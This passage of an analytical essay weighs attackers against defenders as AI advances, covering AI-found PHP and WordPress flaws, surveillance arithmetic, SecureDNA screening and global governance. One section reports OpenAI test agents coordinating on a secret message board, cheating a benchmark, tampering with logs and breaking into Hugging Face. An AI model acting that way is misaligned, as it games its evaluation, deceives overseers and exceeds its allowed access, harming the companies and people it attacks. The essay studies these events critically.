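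PHP's maintainers arranged for the biggest web hosts to get fixes before the public release on October 21. Word got out early, and the British and EU cybersecurity agencies advised organizations to take systems offline. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attempted attacks began on October 17, four days before the public release. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) says the flaws leaked, while Whittaker thinks the secrecy largely held. Both could be right, since a rumour that a serious flaw exists is much less useful to an attacker than instructions for exploiting it.

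On October 22, a day after the fix was released, about one million PHP services on the internet had it and more than 41 million were still running affected versions, according to figures in Greig (2026), *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*. But the expected wave of mass hacking didn't come, partly because an older protection shuffles where a program keeps things in memory, so that an attacker can't easily find them. Many of the attack programs on social media worked only in laboratory conditions, and some didn't work at all.

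By October 26, one research group had recorded more than 50,000 attack requests from 70 countries, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. The only confirmed successes at that point were on decoy servers that a researcher had made easy to attack. Three days later, Greig (2026), in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, reported at least six successful attacks and an alleged Chinese campaign against servers affiliated with the US government. The attackers in that campaign also used AI and took control of 25 servers, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026).

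By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. The damage known so far is small for a flaw in most of the web, so defenders clearly did better than attackers at first. But Whittaker attributes part of this to luck, since these particular bugs were hard to exploit. At least two security firms built attacks that could get past the memory protection, so the protection delayed attackers but didn't make the servers safe.

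OpenAI presented the episode as proof that AI can find such flaws before criminals do. But Calif had used only models that anyone could get, and thought that knowing PHP's history mattered more than the model. Somebody else could have bought the same tools and looked in the same place. The defenders were first partly because OpenAI had paid for an audit.

### When the attackers were faster

Defenders did worse in July 2026, after a researcher found a similarly serious flaw in WordPress, a program many people use to build websites. CyberInsider, a security news site, reports that Adam Kues of Searchlight Cyber gave GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra a clean copy of the WordPress code and a prompt adapted from one for hard mathematical problems. The model found the flaw and worked out how to use it to take control of a site. The security company Securonix says this took about ten hours of the model's time and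 cost roughly $25. Kues doubted that any researcher could have done it that quickly without AI.

Two other teams then reproduced the complete attack over a weekend. Working versions were public before most administrators had installed the fix, and attackers were soon exploiting the flaw. People could find the flaw by asking an AI to compare the old code with the new, because the fix shows what was wrong.

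Releasing a software fix starts a race between users who install it and attackers who study it to find the flaw it repairs. AI helps people write and study fixes faster, but it does little for a shop owner who hasn't heard that the website needs an update. Automatic updates would help that owner more than a better bug-finder. If developers found nearly every flaw before release, as Buterin hopes, they would avoid this race for new software, but the old code already running would still have its flaws.

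These cases are an imperfect guide to physical weapons, because software is easier to defend in some ways and easier to attack in others. Once somebody has written a fix, copying it costs almost nothing, and a company can often restore a hacked server from a backup. With a biological attack, each vaccine dose has to be manufactured, and deaths can't be reversed. But an exploit needs no laboratory, and an attacker whose first attempt fails can try again a minute later. A biological attacker might need months for each attempt and could be infected in the process.

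The delay in installing a defence probably does carry over from software to physical defences. The PHP fix was free and in the headlines, yet nearly all affected services lacked it a day later. Air filters cost money, and somebody has to fit them in each building, so installing them would take much longer. A society that waits for an attack before installing them will mostly be too late for that attack.

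### How quickly a capability gets cheap

A capability usually appears first in an expensive model that its developer can restrict. Open-weight models follow the best closed ones by a few months, according to *Beyond the Binary*, and the price then keeps falling. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the research organization Forethought, gives the same tenfold yearly fall that Altman describes. In late 2022, GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. By March 2025, a model that scored better on a broad test of knowledge cost about $0.04, a 500-fold drop.

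These two trends give defenders different amounts of time to prepare. Suppose the best restricted model can find a dangerous technique with $100,000 of computing. Within months, a well-funded group might be able to do the same with an open model and no safeguards. If the cost fell tenfold each year, it would be $100 after three years, and almost anyone could afford it. In this example, defenders have months to prepare for a few rich attackers and about three years for everybody else.

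The tenfold figure comes from a test of knowledge, and the price of long and difficult work may fall at a different rate. The same trend also makes defence cheaper. If finding a serious flaw costs $25, a small charity can afford to check its own website. That helps only if someone at the charity runs the check, whereas an attack needs only a few willing people.

The price of AI matters most when AI carries out most of an attack. In the WordPress case, $25 of computing bought nearly everything an attacker needed. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory, using the models more didn't improve results in growing cells. Cheap AI could therefore raise N for software much sooner than for biology, where people would still need laboratories, materials and practical skill. The gap would shrink if laboratory work became cheap too. Forethought expects rapid technological progress to make genes cheaper to produce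 and to reduce the expertise needed to engineer a pathogen.

### Attackers that are not people

So far N has been a count of people. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, a safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published the results in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

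OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work separately on a very hard cybersecurity test. About 1,200 of them found each other through a secret message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). The agent that created the board was running out of computing budget, so it handed its work to a successor that had more. The successor assigned jobs to the other agents.

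The agents were trying to cheat on the test. They found a universal way to do it within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it, including by tampering with logs (Greenblatt, 2026). The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort, and about 700 agents joined.

Unlike the people in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, these agents were only trying to do well on a test. If AI systems will break into real computers for that, counting only people with murderous motives leaves out some possible attackers.

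We can't estimate p directly from the share of agents involved in the incident. If there were at least 20,000 agents, the 700 were at most 3.5% of them, and 3.5% is far higher than one in a million. But OpenAI had given them a hacking test, and they attacked a company's computers without trying to kill anyone. A system that is willing to steal information may still refuse to help cause a plague.

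The incident also undermines the assumption that attackers act independently. If 1,200 agents joined the 3,000 dangerous biologists in Sotos's model, each with the same one-in-a-million yearly chance of ending civilization, the median lifetime would fall from 231 years to 165. But agents that run on the same model and share a message board may all behave well for years and then go wrong together. The formula would give the same answer whether agents went wrong separately or together, but if they did so together, defenders would face an organized force of hundreds instead of a single attacker.

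Agents are easier to watch than people in one respect, because they run on a company's computers and leave transcripts. Outside investigators used these transcripts to reconstruct what had happened. A developer can read everything its agents write without putting people under surveillance, although these agents did try to alter the logs. One of the investigators, giving a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot and said it might be the last we get.

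### Why weapons differ

Forethought expects AI to produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years, but not to speed up every field equally. Research that relies on reasoning or simulation, such as computer science and computational biology, would accelerate most. Drug development would accelerate less, because it needs slow experiments on people. Political institutions might hardly speed up at all. To illustrate this gap between technology and institutions, Forethought imagines the century from 1925 to 2025 with all its technology, but with everyone awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

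This unevenness could favour attackers in biology if they can design a pathogen mostly on a computer while defenders wait for vaccine trial results. But attackers need experiments too, because a design that works in a simulation may fail in a living body. Some defences also avoid the delay. Air filters, for example, don't rely on an immune response that has to be tested in a long trial, which is another reason to prioritise them over vaccines when technology moves quickly.

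Forethought discusses four kinds of highly destructive technology, including engineered pathogens and swarms of tiny armed drones. An engineered pathogen could be worse than the Black Death, which killed between a third and a half of Europe's people. Without substantial preparation, a single release could kill most people on Earth. Drone swarms could be made in secret, since one drone for every living person would fit inside a large aircraft hangar. The drones are currently much cheaper to build than to defend against.

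Nuclear arsenals could also grow enormously if robots expanded the world's industry. Forethought considers a catastrophic nuclear winter unlikely even after a full-scale war with today's weapons, but much more likely if arsenals were orders of magnitude larger. The fourth technology, atomically precise manufacturing, would build objects by guiding individual molecules into place. It could make medicines and computer chips, but also nearly any of the weapons above.

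These dangers involve different attackers. A small group might be able to carry out an attack with a pathogen, so this could be a Type-1 vulnerability. An arsenal thousands of times larger than today's would belong to a government, which brings back the first-strike problem. A missile shield could make that problem worse even before it was finished, because rivals might attack while they still could. Installing filters in more buildings wouldn't give rivals the same reason to attack.

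The harm need not be intentional, either. Forethought calculates that if fusion power stations produced half as much energy as the Earth receives from the sun, their waste heat would warm the planet by tens of degrees. This resembles Bostrom's "worse global warming" scenario, and air filters and surveillance of terrorists would not prevent it.

Putting this together with the trial and the software cases gives a rough picture of the balance in each field:

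| Field | What holds attackers back | What holds defenders back | Who seems to be ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Skill, which AI supplies cheaply | Owners who are slow to update | Attackers just after a fix appears, perhaps defenders in the long run |
| Contagious disease | Laboratory skill and materials | Filters, detectors and vaccines not yet in place | Defenders while attacks stay difficult, attackers if they become easy |
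| Armed drones | Making and controlling huge numbers | The cost of stopping each drone | Attackers |
| Nuclear weapons | Scarce fissile material | No good protection against a blast | Defenders, as long as the material stays scarce |
| Atomically precise manufacturing | Nobody has a general-purpose version | Nobody knows what to defend against | Unknown |

The last column is a judgement that better evidence could change. In three of the five rows, though, the main protection today is that the attack is hard to carry out. This is the kind of protection that a superintelligence with robots would be most likely to remove.

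The two sides also have unequal burdens of proof. A Type-1 vulnerability in one field is enough to make the world vulnerable, so an optimist has to be right about every field, including undiscovered ones, while a pessimist can be wrong about software, drones and nuclear weapons as long as they are right about disease. But a pessimist whose case rests on one field has to explain why general surveillance is better than a solution to that particular problem, such as filtering the air.

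Forethought thinks that a technological explosion would significantly raise the yearly risk of a global catastrophe for many years. It still thinks people can change the outcome by installing germicidal lamps, stockpiling protective equipment and tracking new pathogens as soon as possible. These measures are close to the biological part of Buterin's d/acc. Someone can therefore expect attackers to gain the advantage first and still think defence is the best use of money.

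### What would change people's minds

A decade without a devastating attack would be only weak evidence of safety. If such attacks succeeded once every 20 years on average, there would be about a 61% chance of seeing none in ten years. The world could be far too dangerous to last a few centuries and still look safe to most people who had lived in it for a decade. Measuring N and s directly would be more informative.

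Optimists should worry much more if Hong and colleagues' trial were repeated with current models and a third of the novices finished the core tasks. A large benefit for biology graduates would be nearly as alarming. It would be worse still if an open-weight model gave the same help a few months later, because nobody could withdraw it. In software, optimists should worry if there were several cases like WordPress in a row, with attackers exploiting flaws on a large scale within hours even though defenders had the best models first.

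Pessimists should relax somewhat if trials larger or longer than the original kept finding little benefit as the models improved. Trials of the same size and length could easily miss a real benefit again. Pessimists should also take comfort if most web servers started installing critical fixes within hours, or if cities that filtered their indoor air had far fewer outbreaks than similar cities that didn't. It would also be reassuring if, in many large tests, AI agents that had the opportunity to join an attack reported it instead.

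None of this would rule out a recipe for ruin that nobody has thought of. Nielsen worries that such recipes may exist. Whether they do depends on what nature allows, which no trial with today's techniques can test. Someone who shares that worry could accept every encouraging result above and still want another way to stop an attacker when defences would fail.

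## Could surveillance work without ending in tyranny?

Surveillance is the most general way to stop an attacker when defences would fail, because the watchers don't need to know in advance what the weapon will be. But a free society could live with it only if it caught nearly every attacker without ruining the lives of many innocent people, and the people running it couldn't turn it against everyone else.

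### Finding 1,000 people among eight billion

Suppose that 1,000 of the world's eight billion people are plotting mass murder, and that an AI program checks everybody once. Even if it wrongly flags only 0.01% of innocent people, it will flag 800,000 of them, or 800 for every plotter.

Bostrom thinks a frightened public would accept jailing up to 100 innocent people for every plotter. To stay within that ratio, the program could wrongly flag only 100,000 people, or about 0.00125% of the population. The ratio fits his 1% threshold for jailing someone, because if every prisoner had exactly a 1% chance of attempting an attack, 99 out of every 100 would be innocent.

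The rarer the attackers are, the worse these ratios get:

| Attackers among eight billion people | Innocent people flagged per attacker at a 0.01% error rate | Error rate that allows 100 innocent people per attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 100 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 0.00125% |
| 80 | 10,000 | 0.0001% |

The first row uses Bostrom's guess that one person in a million wants a catastrophe. If Brewer is right that far fewer do, the world is safer, but universal surveillance harms many more innocent people for each attacker it finds.

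A freedom tag would also monitor people continuously instead of checking them once. If the program's 0.01% error rate applied every day, it would flag 800,000 innocent people a day. To flag only 100,000 in a year, it could wrongly flag no more than one in 29 million people per day.

How bad this is depends on what happens to people after the program flags them. If an officer spent ten minutes on each case, about 17,000 officers could review 800,000 cases in a working day. Most of the people flagged might never find out. A second check that cleared 99% of the innocent would leave 8,000 of them, or eight per plotter, but it would work that well only if it used different evidence from the program's. Otherwise, a vaccine researcher who grows dangerous viruses would look suspicious to both the program and the officer for the same reason.

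The system also has to avoid missing people. If it catches 99% of 1,000 plotters, ten get through. If each of them could release a pathogen that kills billions, the system could miss only about one plotter in a million, the same standard as for defences in the earlier arithmetic. Making the system more sensitive usually makes it flag more innocent people, so it is very hard to meet both requirements at once.

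Existing systems are far less accurate than this, and their human checks are often weak. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems that governments, police forces and armies have used in six countries. One is Lavender, which the Israeli military used to identify suspected militants in Gaza. Its error rate was about 10%. The military said that analysts verified each target, but investigative reports found that they spent about 20 seconds confirming that the target was male. In the United States, police who search Flock Safety's database of vehicle sightings have to record a reason, but many enter reasons too vague for auditors to use.

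The people reviewing the freedom tags would face similar pressure. A government that allowed 20 seconds per case could cut its officers from 17,000 to about 560. It would still formally have human oversight, but the second check would clear almost no one.

### What it would cost

Bostrom calculated in 2019 that if the cost of monitoring one person fell to about $140 a year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1% of world GDP.

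For the 7.7 billion people alive then, the total would have been about $1.1 trillion. That was about 1.2% of world output at market exchange rates (roughly $88 trillion), but about 0.8% at purchasing power parity (roughly $140 trillion), which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. Bostrom's claim was therefore true only at purchasing power parity. Today the share would be about 1% at market exchange rates and a little over half a percent at purchasing power parity.

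Cameras and chips cost much the same everywhere, so market exchange rates are the better guide for them, while purchasing power is the better guide for officers' wages. Neither average shows the burden on poor countries. Where output per person is $1,000 a year, $140 is 14% of it. Richer countries would probably have to pay for much of the system, and they would then expect some control over it.

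AI has made the analysis much cheaper. Suppose a person says and hears 50,000 words a day, or about 24 million tokens a year. At GPT-3.5's late-2022 price of $20 per million tokens, having a model read the transcript would have cost about $490 a year. At $0.04 per million tokens, the price Forethought gives for a better model in March 2025, it would cost about $1.

Analysing video takes more computing. If a picture counts as 250 tokens, analysing one every ten seconds for 16 hours a day would cost about $21 a year at the same price. Analysing one every second would cost $210. These estimates leave out devices, storage and staff, and such a cheap model would make many mistakes. Still, a crude version of the system now looks achievable for $140.

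This has a downside, because the money and staff needed for surveillance used to limit what governments could do. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time employees for a population of 16 million, or one for every 180 people. At that ratio, watching the whole world would take more than 40 million employees, any of whom might leak a secret or refuse an order. Sania and colleagues point out that AI greatly reduces both the money and the labour that mass surveillance needs. A government that can monitor everyone with a small staff has less reason to choose carefully whom it watches, and needs fewer people to cooperate.

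### A system on standby

Very effective surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, help majorities suppress unpopular beliefs and make people more guarded. In a note, Bostrom considers a worse possibility, that rulers could kill a large part of their own population. This would usually cause a revolt and wreck the economy, but neither risk would deter rulers who had an AI police force that could suppress any revolt and robots that could do people's jobs. Bostrom adds that such rulers would also have less reason to kill, since they would already be secure and rich. Even so, people's safety would depend on what their rulers happened to want.

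One way to limit these harms is to build the surveillance system in advance and leave most of it switched off. Bostrom suggests building it early because there might be no time to do so once a danger appeared. Until then, people could live almost as they do now.

Bostrom also quotes the main objection, from Julian Sanchez, a writer on privacy. Sanchez imagines compulsory cameras in every home that the police may turn on only with a warrant. The police might obey the law scrupulously for many years, but the cameras would be hard to remove and far too powerful a tool if people who were panicked, malicious or too sure of their own judgement came to power. Bostrom accepts that this is a real risk and calls such a system "turnkey totalitarianism".

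Bostrom replies that refusing to build the system might be riskier. A government that started building it after an attack would be in a hurry and might care little about safeguards. A careful project in calm times could make that rushed effort unnecessary, and so lower the overall risk of tyranny.

Whether building a surveillance system carefully in advance would lower the risk of tyranny depends on the odds. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a crisis this century leads to a hastily built system, and that half of such systems end in tyranny. Waiting then carries a 10% risk. Even if the careful project removed that risk completely, its own risk of tyranny would have to stay below 10% for it to be safer than waiting. If there were a 0.5% chance each year that someone used the system to impose tyranny, the total risk would reach about 10% after 21 years. The careful project would therefore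 have to stay safe for a very long time, through many changes of government.

This comparison includes only the risk of tyranny. Bostrom thinks a somewhat higher risk might be worth accepting if the system also prevented devastation. But the argument from pre-emption holds only if a frightened government would be satisfied with the careful system and its safeguards. Such a government might instead remove the safeguards and use the existing cameras.

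The six cases that Sania and colleagues studied give some support to both sides. Three of the systems followed a security crisis. One of them, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform in Xinjiang, combines medical, location and biometric records on Uyghurs, and officials have used it for mass detention. This is the kind of crash programme that Bostrom wants to pre-empt.

Moscow's Sfera began as a way for metro passengers to pay with their faces. By 2022 the authorities had used it to detain 141 residents for taking part in protests. Others who had protested previously said police arrested them before major holidays, when no protest had begun. Russia's 2022 law on biometric data could not protect them, because it exempts police and security services.

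Amsterdam also introduced its welfare fraud detection system, SlimmeCheck, without a crisis. Tests showed that it was more likely to wrongly flag applications from non-citizens. The city dismantled it after a series of audits. It is the only one of the six that officials have formally shut down.

Six cases can't show how often surveillance systems go wrong, especially since Sania and colleagues looked for features that enable repression and left those that might prevent it for later research. But the difference between Moscow and Amsterdam suggests that a calm start matters less than whether outsiders can inspect the system and get it closed. Amsterdam could live without SlimmeCheck, but a world that relied on the High-tech Panopticon to prevent devastation would find it hard to let outsiders close it, because that might let an attacker through.

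### Could repression create more attackers?

In an essay defending the Enlightenment values of political liberty and technological progress, Maxwell Tabarrok argues that a surveillance state could increase the risk of catastrophe. To prevent attacks, the state would first have to stay in power, so it would have strong reasons to crush dissent and find scapegoats. It might also block inventions that threatened its position, including some that would have protected people. This argument doesn't rely on the value of privacy. Like Buterin, Tabarrok sees a danger in the AI that would run the surveillance.

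The historical record supports Tabarrok on one point. States have killed many millions of their own citizens, and no individual or small group has killed nearly as many. A person who fears mass death therefore has good reason to fear an unchecked government at least as much as a lone attacker.

Tabarrok is less convincing about how the state would behave. He thinks at least 15% of people would strongly resist such a government, and that executing them could be a catastrophe on the scale Bostrom fears. But the 15% figure is a guess, and governments often control opponents without killing them. Surveillance might also last only until better vaccines or other defences were ready. Tabarrok would presumably answer that a government with this much power would rarely agree that it was time to give it up.

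Milan Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, worries that repression could produce the people it is supposed to stop. *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, his reply to Bostrom in the journal *Global Policy*, names this effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. During China's Cultural Revolution, Red Guards beat Ye Wenjie's father to death in front of her. She comes to despise humanity, and when she later receives a message from an alien civilization, she invites it to invade.

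Ćirković proposes that totalitarian regimes and ideologies radicalize a significant fraction of the apocalyptic residual. If so, a vicious circle could develop in which more surveillance makes a society more oppressive, oppression creates more would-be destroyers, and the government responds with still more surveillance.

The false alarms show how this might happen. If the police treated 800,000 innocent people as suspected mass murderers, and the experience led one in 1,000 of them to plot mass murder, there would be 800 new plotters in addition to the original 1,000.

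Even so, surveillance could do more good than harm if it worked well enough. Suppose it tripled the number of attackers but stopped 99% of them. The number who got through would be 3% of what it was before. If it stopped only half of them, that number would rise by 50%. So the vicious circle is most dangerous where surveillance is harsh but unreliable. By Bostrom's reasoning about motives, if halving the residual would remove only 5 or 10% of the Type-1 risk, doubling it would add only about as much.

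Ćirković cites a novel and scholarship on totalitarianism to support the idea, but has no data on how many attackers repression creates. In the novel, Ye's main ally is a billionaire who came to the same hatred through environmental ideology. Aum Shinrikyo grew up in democratic Japan. Repression is therefore plausibly one source of such people, but ending it wouldn't remove them all.

Ćirković offers these points more as additions to Bostrom's proposals than as objections, and accepts that in an unlucky world something like the High-tech Panopticon might be necessary. He would first try to draw people away from extremist movements, and to map possible technologies so that researchers could spot dangerous ones early. Such a map would let governments watch a few risky activities instead of everybody. But it would also be extremely useful to an attacker, so parts of it would have to stay secret.

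Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, describes a similar problem in *The Coming Wave* (2023), written with Michael Bhaskar. If AI and synthetic biology spread freely, somebody may use them to cause a catastrophe, but governments that try to prevent this by watching and controlling everyone may create a dystopia. Suleyman doesn't think giving up new technology would solve the problem, because he expects a stagnant society to end in disaster too. He wants to find a narrow path between openness and control, using measures such as audits, limits on key equipment and international agreements. His dilemma is most severe if only total surveillance would work, so it matters whether more limited surveillance would be enough.

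### Seeing only what is necessary

Bostrom mentions a possible solution, which he calls structured transparency. A monitoring system would show each party only the information it needs, and would operate only if several independent parties agreed. A police officer might learn that someone had bought a dangerous combination of chemicals, but not what medicines they took. Software would remove names and other details that the officer didn't need.

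Suppose that five organizations must all agree before anyone can open a person's recordings, and that each has a 10% chance of giving in to an improper request. If they decide independently, the chance that all five give in is one in 100,000. But safeguards against abuse can delay proper requests too. If each organization answers in time 99% of the time, an urgent, proper request will fail about 5% of the time, which is a high failure rate when a city is at stake. Requiring any four of the five to agree would cut the failure rate to about 0.1%, but raise the chance of abuse to about one in 2,200.

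Bostrom thinks there may be no fundamental barrier to a surveillance system that does its official job well and is also somewhat resistant to misuse, but he is much less sure that anyone would build one in practice. The design might have flaws that appear only after years of normal use. Even if the system worked perfectly, other countries might copy it without the democratic safeguards.

Nielsen has a more ambitious goal, "provably beneficial surveillance". It would have to suppress catastrophic risks while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as those people have today, including many kinds of privacy and the freedom to develop most science and technology. Nielsen uses "provably" to mean backed by mathematical proofs where they are possible, and by very strong practical safeguards everywhere else.

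Nielsen offers surveillance as an alternative to provably safe AI, which protects people only if the developers of superintelligence choose to make it safe. Surveillance could also deal with developers who don't. He is somewhat encouraged that Apple, Google, Microsoft and the National Security Agency seem to have done little harm to individuals, given how much they know. Apple knows more about him than the Stasi knew about most East Germans. But Apple can't imprison him and loses customers if it abuses their trust, while an agency with the power to intercept attackers would have neither limit.

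Nielsen therefore looks for improvements that past surveillance systems mostly lacked: outside oversight, work shared among groups with different motives, and effective competition. He doesn't work out a design, and some of these ideas are in tension. He notes that surveillance naturally tends more toward monopoly than computing does, which would make competition hard to arrange.

Dividing surveillance among many parties can also make abuse harder to stop. Flock Safety's cameras cover more than 6,000 American cities, and local businesses and homeowners' associations own much of the data. Sania and colleagues found that informal sharing lets federal agencies get around state laws, and that it is unclear who is responsible when something goes wrong. Each party therefore needs real power to refuse, and someone has to be accountable for the whole system.

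### Screening DNA without reading it

One small part of a surveillance system already works roughly as Bostrom and Nielsen hope. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer wants part of a dangerous virus. If they sent every order to a government office with a list of forbidden sequences, the office would learn every customer's research secrets. Publishing the list instead would show attackers what to make.

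SecureDNA, a nonprofit, offers companies a free screening service that uses encryption to avoid both problems. In simplified form, it works like this:

1. The company's software cuts an order into short overlapping fragments. With fragments 30 letters long, an order of 1,000 letters produces 971 of them.
2. The software turns each fragment into a number and disguises it by raising it to a secret random power.
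3. It sends the disguised numbers to several servers run by different organizations. Each server holds one part of a secret key. It applies its part and returns the result, without being able to tell what the fragment was.
4. The company's software combines the results and removes its own disguise. It now has each fragment in a form scrambled by the full key, although it has never seen the key.
5. Another server compares these scrambled fragments with a list of dangerous ones, which somebody has scrambled with the same key. If there is a match, the company holds the order until the customer proves that they have permission.

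An example with small numbers shows why this works. Suppose that a fragment becomes the number 5 and the company's random power is 2, so it sends 5² = 25. The key is 3, split between one server that holds 1 and another that holds 2. The first server returns 25¹ = 25, and the second returns 25² = 625. The company multiplies these to get 15,625, then takes the square root to undo its own power, which leaves 125, or 5³. If the fragment is dangerous, the list also contains 125, so the two match. Anyone could undo these calculations with a calculator, but the real system uses a kind of arithmetic in which nobody knows a practical way to work backwards.

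This kind of screening can produce far fewer false alarms than a program that interprets behaviour. There are about a billion billion possible DNA fragments 30 letters long. If the list had a billion entries, an order for 1,000 random letters would match one by chance less than once in a million. Real DNA isn't random, and harmless organisms share some sequences with dangerous ones, so the designers have to remove the shared fragments from the list.

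SecureDNA also protects people when AI safeguards fail. According to Nielsen, a team led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who helped found SecureDNA, needed only a few hundred dollars to retrain an open language model to be far more helpful to someone making a pandemic agent. That person would still have to get the DNA. Suleyman praises SecureDNA for similar reasons.

The encryption doesn't solve several other problems. A company has to know what it is making, so the police or a thief could still get a customer's order from it. If enough of the organizations with parts of the key worked with whoever ran the list, they could test guesses about what people had ordered. Because the list is secret, the public can't easily check it. A government that controlled the list could add a harmless sequence to find out who was working with that sequence, unless independent experts reviewed every change.

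Attackers have ways around the screening too. They can order from a company that doesn't use it, and nearly all the suppliers in the test that Amodei cites filled a dangerous order. They may own a machine that makes DNA without checking it, or use an AI to design a pathogen so unlike known ones that no fragment is on the list. Laws could make companies and machine makers screen orders, and AI could help predict new threats for the list, but neither would stop a trusted scientist whose permission gets them past every check.

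This method's greatest limitation is that it depends on two features of DNA synthesis that easy nukes would lack. Most people who want a long piece of DNA need a specialist machine to make it, and experts can describe many of the dangerous sequences in advance.

To catch someone building a weapon at home, an AI would have to interpret what people were doing, as in the High-tech Panopticon or Kokotajlo's auditing scheme. Cryptography could hide everything except the AI's conclusion, but that conclusion could still be wrong. Citizens would also need to know what the AI was looking for, because someone could redirect the same program from bomb makers to protest organizers. To prevent this, several independent parties would have to approve every change to its instructions.

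### Who can say no to the government?

A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US government shows how hard it is to give outside parties that kind of independence. Anthropic had a contract to supply its Claude models to the military, but its terms barred their use for domestic surveillance or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon demanded permission for every lawful use, according to Open Magazine's *The Claude War* (2026). Limiting the military to lawful uses would have protected citizens less than it seems to, because the Constitution probably allows some kinds of mass surveillance, as Amodei has pointed out.

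Anthropic refused, and in February the government designated it a supply chain risk. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). That deal may have contained limits, but it gave the government another supplier.

Each side has won in court. In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing the government's views on AI. ABC News reports that she found officials had wanted to make an example of the company and had no real basis for believing it would sabotage its own model.

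In September an appeals court upheld a separate designation under a 2018 law, by two votes to one. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the designation bars the military and its contractors from using Claude. The court noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority thought this helped justify the Pentagon's decision, and held that the President and the Secretary of War must decide how to balance the risks. Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

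The majority has a reasonable case. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and an army can't rely on a tool that may refuse an order in the middle of an operation. But structured transparency requires the same features that led the Pentagon to consider Claude a security risk. Each party has to be able to refuse, and the software has to enforce that refusal even when officials object.

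An AI company that sells to the government is therefore a weak choice to hold one of the keys, since the government can punish it or buy from a competitor. The one-in-100,000 chance of abuse in the example with five organizations assumes that they decide independently. If one minister could replace any organization that refused, the chance of abuse would be close to the chance that the minister wanted it. Courts, legislatures and organizations in other countries would be better choices because they are harder to replace, though they would usually take longer to answer an urgent request.

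## Does safety require a single world authority?

Courts and foreign organizations may be able to restrain a government that monitors its own citizens, but they can't protect those citizens from a pathogen released in a country that monitors no one. If one such release can kill billions of people, everyone's safety depends on the least careful state.

### The country that refuses

Bostrom gets from this problem to global governance in six steps:

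1. Somebody discovers a way to kill billions of people with a single release.
2. A few people, who could live anywhere, would use it.
3. States can stop them only by policing their own populations with almost perfect reliability.
4. Some state may decline, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy.
5. An attack that starts there would reach everyone else.
6. So the other states need a reliable way to make that state comply.

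In the earlier example, a billion capable people made about 1,000 attempts a year. Suppose that every country but one stops all its attackers, and that the exception has 0.1% of the capable people, roughly Austria's share of the world population. There would still be about one attempt a year. If other defences stopped 99% of attempts, the risk of a successful attack would be about 1% a year, or 63% over a century. If ten attackers a year also moved there from other countries, the yearly risk would rise to about 10%.

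Universal compliance is hard to achieve even when nearly everyone is willing. If each of the United Nations' 193 members independently had a 99% chance of complying in a given year, the chance that all of them complied would be about 14%.

The argument is much weaker for other weapons. A person with an easy nuke destroys one city at a time and has to get past the police of the country they attack. If filters and testers can contain a disease, protected countries can tolerate a careless neighbour, as they now tolerate neighbours with weak health systems.

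Even for the worst pathogen, the sixth step doesn't require a world state. The capacity Bostrom wants need only settle the few disputes that could devastate civilization, such as arms races and wars between great powers. In the "safe first strike" case, an authority could order every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons, and could send inspectors to check. It could also keep some weapons of its own, in case a state secretly rebuilt its arsenal.

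A dominant superpower could also fill this role, and Bostrom adds that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, its methods need not be fully legitimate. He is describing what would work, without judging whether it would be fair. The claim leaves out how a country would become so dominant, which matters because rivals who saw it happening would have a strong reason to attack first.

### Why Bostrom would not wait

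This argument leaves open when to create such an authority. Bostrom thinks it would be unwise to wait until a specific danger appears and count on having enough time then. His main evidence is the Cold War.

Both superpowers accepted that nuclear war was possible. President Kennedy later put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would have led to nuclear war at between one in three and one in two, though some prominent scholars think the risk was always very low. Countries spent well over $10 trillion on nuclear arms. Getting rid of most of them would have been safer and cheaper, but decades of negotiation produced only limited disarmament.

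A greater danger might persuade governments to act where past ones did not, but Bostrom thinks we can't rely on this, because a worse technology might also give states stronger reasons to cheat on agreements or stay out of them. The record of international cooperation is mixed. The Montreal Protocol succeeded, but states have made much slower progress on climate change, where cooperation costs far more.

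An agreement also takes time, even when everyone sees the need for it. Governments have to explain the problem, answer objections, negotiate terms and set up institutions. One reluctant country can delay this for decades, and by the time it agrees, another may have changed its mind. The danger might arrive before most people believe in it, especially if officials can't describe it without revealing how to cause it. A superpower could act faster, but only if it already had the power to overrule everybody. In that case, as Bostrom points out, a weak form of global governance would already exist.

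This is a good reason to start early, but it doesn't settle what to start with. An international inspectorate for biological laboratories could save years in a crisis even if it had no power to compel anyone.

### A treaty about AI alone

Kokotajlo wants countries to govern the development of AGI together. He grants that this would create a dominant power of a kind, but one roughly like the UN Security Council, which he doesn't consider the really dangerous kind. He thinks joint governance would be reasonably likely to work even if attackers generally have the advantage over defenders, as he believes they do with AI.

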